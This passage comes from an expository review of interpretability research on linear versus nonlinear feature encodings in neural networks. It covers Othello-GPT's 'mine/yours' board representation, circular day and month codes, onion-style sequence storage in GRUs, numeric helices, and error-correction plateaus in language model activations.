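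| MLP, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

At every layer, the linear probe with the new labels did better than the MLP with the old ones.

The reason is that colour is an exclusive-or (XOR) of ownership and turn.

| Current player | Piece is | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black |
| Black | yours | white |
| White | mine | white |
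| White | yours | black |

A piece is black when either it belongs to the current player or the current player is White, but not both. Suppose the network stores ownership along one direction as s, which is +1 for the current player's pieces and −1 for the opponent's. It stores the turn along another direction as t, which is +1 for Black and −1 for White. Every linear probe then outputs A·s + B·t plus a constant, for some numbers A and B. Black pieces have s = t, so the variable part is A + B or −A − B, which average zero. White pieces have s = −t, so it is A − B or −A + B, which also average zero. Since no choice of A and B separates the averages, a logistic regression trained on balanced data sets both to zero and gives every piece a 50% chance of being black.

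The accuracies fit this account. About 53% of squares are empty, and the network stores emptiness linearly. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right on 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of squares, close to the accuracy both teams measured for linear colour probes.

In *Actually Othello GPT Has a Linear Emergent World*, the blog post that preceded the paper, Nanda describes how he found the right variable. A neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to "D1 is white and E2 is black" on odd moves and to the reverse on even moves. He then trained a linear probe on odd moves only. The probe was nearly perfect and transferred reasonably well to even moves once he flipped its output. The flip is strong evidence against interference, because the probe would have kept its sign if the turn had merely added noise to a fixed colour direction. There was also little need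 to superpose the board features, since 64 squares with three states each need at most 128 directions and the network had 512 dimensions.

Nanda suspects that the MLP probe extracted ownership and turn, then computed their XOR itself. According to his post, Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, an author of both papers, had expected a truly nonlinear one.

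### What the Othello edits show

A probe can read information that the network never uses, so Nanda and colleagues also edited the activations. To turn "yours" into "mine" on one square, they added a multiple of the "mine" direction at the chosen layers. They then counted the illegal moves that the network predicted and the legal moves that it missed, judged by the altered board. The table gives the average number of these errors over 1,000 positions.

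| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient edit through the MLP probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a piece | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Empty a square | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Both kinds of edit worked, so the success of the gradient edits was not evidence that the encoding was nonlinear. Within a single position the turn is fixed, so changing a piece's colour and changing its owner are the same change. The gradient edits, which followed the MLP probe, therefore probably moved the activation in much the same direction as the other edits. An edit supports a particular encoding only if it would be expected to fail under rival encodings.

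Edits can also fail for reasons unrelated to the encoding. In Othello-GPT, the researchers had to edit several layers to change the predictions. They suggest that later layers may still use unedited information from earlier ones, or that the network may compensate for the edit.

Other evidence favours "mine" and "yours". Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which adopted the same relabelling, points out that whether a move is legal depends only on which pieces are yours and which are your opponent's. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board without supervision at up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned similar board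 features.

One open question is whether to call the Othello encoding linear or nonlinear, since it is nonlinear for "black" and linear for "mine". Nanda and colleagues argue that the natural choice of feature may depend on the observer. They imagine a neuron that stores the square of a distance. Its code is nonlinear for distance but linear for squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation. This is again the problem of fixing the feature list, although in Othello a mechanism and successful edits supported the "mine" label.

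The probe still makes errors, and it becomes less accurate near the end of a game. From about move 30, the network often settles on legal moves in a layer before the one where the probe first reads the whole board correctly. The network may use simpler rules for nearly full boards and leave part of the board uncomputed, or it may compute late boards badly. Neither explanation involves interference or a nonlinear code.

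### Days and months on circles

Engels and colleagues found the circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping sparse autoencoder directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilding activations from one group at a time, and looking at the resulting shapes. The discovery did not come from a failed probe.

Suppose the seven days sit at equal spacing on a circle of radius 1. A probe vector pointing at Monday outputs the cosine of the angle between Monday and the day in question:

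| Day | Monday | Tuesday, Sunday | Wednesday, Saturday | Thursday, Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |

Any threshold between 0.62 and 1 identifies Monday without error. By symmetry, the same holds for every other day, so seven linear probes can each identify one day perfectly. But no single linear probe ranks the days in calendar order. For any probe direction, the days with the highest and lowest outputs are three steps apart on the circle, whereas calendar order would put the neighbours Sunday and Monday at the two ends.

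When a network encodes the days of the week in order around a circle, a linear probe's success depends on which days it has to separate. A line cuts the circle into two arcs, so a probe can separate Saturday and Sunday, which are neighbours, from the other days. It can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, because other days lie between them. Even without noise, the best linear classifier for that task gets only five of the seven days right.

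A circular code also makes a single probe more sensitive to interference. Suppose other features add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 along each axis of the plane.

| | Seven days | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Output for a neighbouring value | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Distance from a midway threshold to either value | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Share of true cases that the single probe misses | 3% | 25% |
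| Errors when choosing the highest of all the probe outputs | 0.001% | 1% |

With the same noise, a probe for "January" misses a quarter of the true cases, while comparing the outputs of all twelve month probes almost always gives the right month. Curvature puts neighbouring months close to the probe's threshold and interference pushes them across it, so the errors can't sensibly be attributed to only one of the two.

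### Is a circle one feature or several?

Two ordinary linear features that share a plane also produce a two-dimensional cloud of points. Engels and colleagues therefore defined a test for whether a multi-dimensional feature is reducible. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts that satisfy either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
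- The parts are never active together, and one has fewer dimensions than the whole feature. The breed of a dog, with a separate axis for each breed, might be an example.

Real activations satisfy neither condition exactly, so the researchers measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two axes over all rotations, meaning how much knowing one value helps predict the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. If two features lie on perpendicular axes and each is active half the time, but never together, a band along one axis contains half the points. For seven evenly spaced points on a circle, a narrow band contains at most two, or 29%. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. Among 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2, the circles for days,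 months and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 28 on a score that combined the two indices.

The test considers only splits into perpendicular parts, which matters for diagnosing probes because superposed features are not perpendicular. Seven yes/no features, "is Monday" to "is Sunday", would produce exactly the heptagon if their representation vectors were evenly spaced around a circle. The test would classify this heptagon as irreducible, even though it stores seven features linearly in two dimensions, much as the pentagon in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues does with five.

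Engels and colleagues offer some evidence that the circle is a single feature. When they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the activations for early phrases moved along the circle towards the previous day and those for late phrases towards the next day, as they would if the model represented time continuously. However, seven separate day features could produce the same positions if the "Sunday" feature were weakly active for early Monday.

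### Editing the circle

To check whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of the 144 month questions and 29 of the 49 day questions, while Mistral 7B correctly answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 also has the circles but correctly answered only 10 of the month questions and 8 of the day questions, so a network can evidently have a circular representation without being able to calculate with it.

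For the two larger models, the edit had three steps:

1. Reduce the activations on the day or month token to their five largest principal components, and fit two linear regressions that predict the cosine and the sine of the day's angle.
2. Replace the activation's position on the circle with the position of a different day.
3. Set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts, so that no copy of the original day remains elsewhere.

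In the early layers, moving the activation to another day's point on the circle changed Mistral's answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about that day. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components. When the activation was moved to points that no real prompt produces, both inside and outside the circle, Mistral's top answer depended on the angle. This is evidence that the model uses the angle to determine the day.

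They also repeated the edit with the plane that the autoencoder had found, without refitting it to the task. At layer 8 the effect was a little weaker, with an average score of −2.01 against −2.58 for the fitted circle, where more negative means a stronger effect. When they applied both planes unchanged at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still worked, scoring −2.32, while the fitted circle's plane had no useful effect, scoring 0.03. An edit fitted to one layer's data can work there without finding the feature that the network carries between layers.

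The edit relies on the circle lying in a linear subspace, as Engels and colleagues accept. Two linear regressions together can read the circle, so the code is nonlinear only for someone using a single probe vector. Engels and colleagues found few such features, and they don't know whether this is because their method misses them, because most have more than two dimensions, or because few exist.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

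In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues present a stronger challenge to linear encoding. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and update a single state vector, to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. After the last token, the state vector has to hold the whole sequence. GRUs with 48 dimensions repeated 95% of sequences exactly, and those with 128 or more repeated all of them.

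The researchers tested each proposed encoding by editing the state rather than probing it. Their first hypothesis was that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace. They trained a rotation of the state vector and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then swapped in, for example, the dimensions for position 3 from another sequence and checked whether the GRU produced the first sequence with its third token replaced by the other's. Their second hypothesis was that pairs of neighbouring tokens have their own subspaces.

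Both edits failed completely in the smallest networks. The method did work on a control network of the same size that was trained differently, which showed that it could work at this size. In the original networks, the update gates, which control how much of each new token enters the state, closed gradually as the sequence went on. This suggested that the network stores the tokens from all positions in the same dimensions but gives each position a different scale, like the layers of an onion. The third edit replaces token A with token B at a given position by adding the learned vector for B minus the one for A, multiplied by a scale that depends only on the position.

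| Share of edits that gave the right sequence | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

A one-dimensional example shows how this affects a probe. Suppose a network stores three digits as z₁ + 0.1z₂ + 0.01z₃, so that 4, 7 and 2 become 4.72. If the digits are random, a linear regression on this number has an R² of 0.99 for the first digit, 0.01 for the second and 0.0001 for the third. A decoder can recover all three by reading the leading digit, subtracting it, multiplying by ten and repeating. A little noise would make the last digit unreadable first.

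Csordás and colleagues call the onion code nonlinear because every direction cuts across several layers. But the evidence suggests the code is linear under the stricter definition, in which a linearly stored feature adds one fixed vector to the activation. The edit that worked adds a fixed vector for each position and pair of tokens, whatever the other tokens are. The 270 combinations of token and position then behave like linearly stored features that share 48 dimensions, many of them in nearly parallel directions of different lengths. In the digit example, the R² values add up to 1, the number of dimensions, as the sum rule for linear storage requires. On this reading, the onion is an extreme form of superposition that no linear probe can undo. However, 13–17% of edits failed in the smallest networks, so the encoding of a token may also depend somewhat on the other tokens.

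This also explains why the failed edits were weak evidence of nonlinear encoding. Swapping a subspace works only if each position is encoded in its own dimensions, and superposed features share dimensions.

It isn't clear how far the result extends to language models. Only the smallest GRUs relied on the onion code alone, and larger ones had separate subspaces once they had room for them. A transformer can use attention to look back at earlier tokens, so it doesn't need to store a whole sequence in one vector as much. Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly with state-space models in mind. These newer language models do carry a recurrent state, but the study did not test any.

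### Spirals and other curved codes for numbers

More recent studies have found curved encodings in ordinary language models. Lee and colleagues cite two papers from 2025. In one, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found spirals for the numbers in two-digit additions in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. In the other, Lei and Cooper found a spiral for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. Engels and colleagues cite an earlier finding, by Adam Yedidia in 2023, that the position vectors GPT-2 learns form a helix.

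Suppose a network stores a number n from 0 to 99 on an idealised helix with three coordinates: n, cos(2πn/10) and sin(2πn/10). Linear regression recovers n perfectly because n is itself a coordinate. A linear probe can also detect any particular last digit, because a line can separate any one of ten points on a circle from the other nine. But even and odd numbers alternate along the helix, so the best linear probe for "n is even" is only about 60% accurate. A researcher who probed for evenness would report that the information was missing or nonlinear, even though a probe for size would show a linear encoding. A real network might also store evenness along a further direction, where a linear probe could detect it.

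Finding that a feature's representations form a particular shape does not show that the network uses that shape. Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2's representations of the numbers from 0 to 100 formed a U-shape, but only for certain prompts, and the U-shape did not affect the model's output.

A search for a linear representation can also fail without revealing a curved one. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, Merullo and colleagues found linear representations for relations between words that often occur together, such as country and capital. They found none for rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive, according to Lee and colleagues' summary.

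### How networks read their own features

A linear probe passes on all the interference it receives, whereas a network can suppress some of it with nonlinear operations. In the earlier example with 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the best linear probe for a typical feature has an R² of about 0.04. A single neuron can compute the dot product with the feature's representation vector, subtract 0.5, set negative results to zero and double the rest, which gives an output with an R² of about 0.89. The next layer would then receive a fairly clean signal, even though the probe's low R² suggests almost pure noise.

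In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim looked for signs of such correction in a trained model. He rotated an activation from an early layer of GPT-2 towards a random direction and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones showed no such plateau. Rotating towards another real activation changed the output sooner than rotating in a random direction, but he later added that a poor baseline might explain much of this difference.

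*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, which Heimersheim wrote with Francisco Ferreira da Silva in 2026, has a more careful design:

1. Take the activations at layer 2 for the last token of 30 short text snippets.
2. Rotate each activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant.
3. Measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves, and record the angle at which the median change crosses a threshold.
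4. Repeat this for mixtures of two directions.

If the network responded only to the overall size of a disturbance, a mixture would cross the threshold as soon as either direction alone, after adjusting for how sensitive the network is to each. If the network is tuned to particular features, a mixture should need a larger rotation, because it lines up only partly with each feature. The exponent p measures this. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the size of the disturbance needed is

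2^(1/2 − 1/p)

times that for one direction alone. This factor is 1 when p = 2 and rises towards 1.41 as p grows.

The main set of candidate feature directions came from at least 30 matched pairs of prompts per concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The strictest control used averaged differences between unrelated activations.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
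| Differences between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Most active sparse autoencoder entries | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions found by maximising the effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between unrelated activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for matched prompts held in five other models, at deeper layers, and with other measures of change, where the means ranged from 2.24 to 2.63.

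The effect is small. With p = 2.42, a disturbance split equally between two directions has to be only 6% larger than one along a single direction to match it. If the same formula held for 100 features, an evenly spread disturbance would have to be about 50% larger. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the exact feature directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them, so the true effect in language models may be larger than measured. The plateau also suppresses small disturbances of every kind, and p does not measure this suppression.

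If networks do correct errors in this way, a linear probe overstates the noise that affects their computation, by an amount that depends on the metric. A well-placed threshold removes most small interference, so a probe's error rate should reflect the network's own accuracy better than the probe's R² does. The network may still be more accurate than the probe, since it can combine many features and correct them again at each layer.

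The study doesn't directly measure whether the interference that causes probe errors also affects the network. The researchers added artificial disturbances, while the interference in a probe's output comes from features that are active in the text. A more direct test would start with a probe's false alarms, such as English texts that it labels French, and subtract just enough of the French direction to bring the probe's output back to normal. If this doesn't change the model's predictions on those texts, but the same subtraction does change them on French texts, the interference affected the probe but not the network's predictions.

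Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give two other interpretations of the plateaus. The networks may have learned to be robust to small disturbances. Or real activations may lie on a curved surface, with the later layers pushing nearby points back onto it, in which case the features need not be fixed directions. An exponent p above 2 is therefore not evidence against curved encodings. It doesn't identify features reliably either. In preliminary results, a search for directions that maximise p turned up directions that did not otherwise behave like features.
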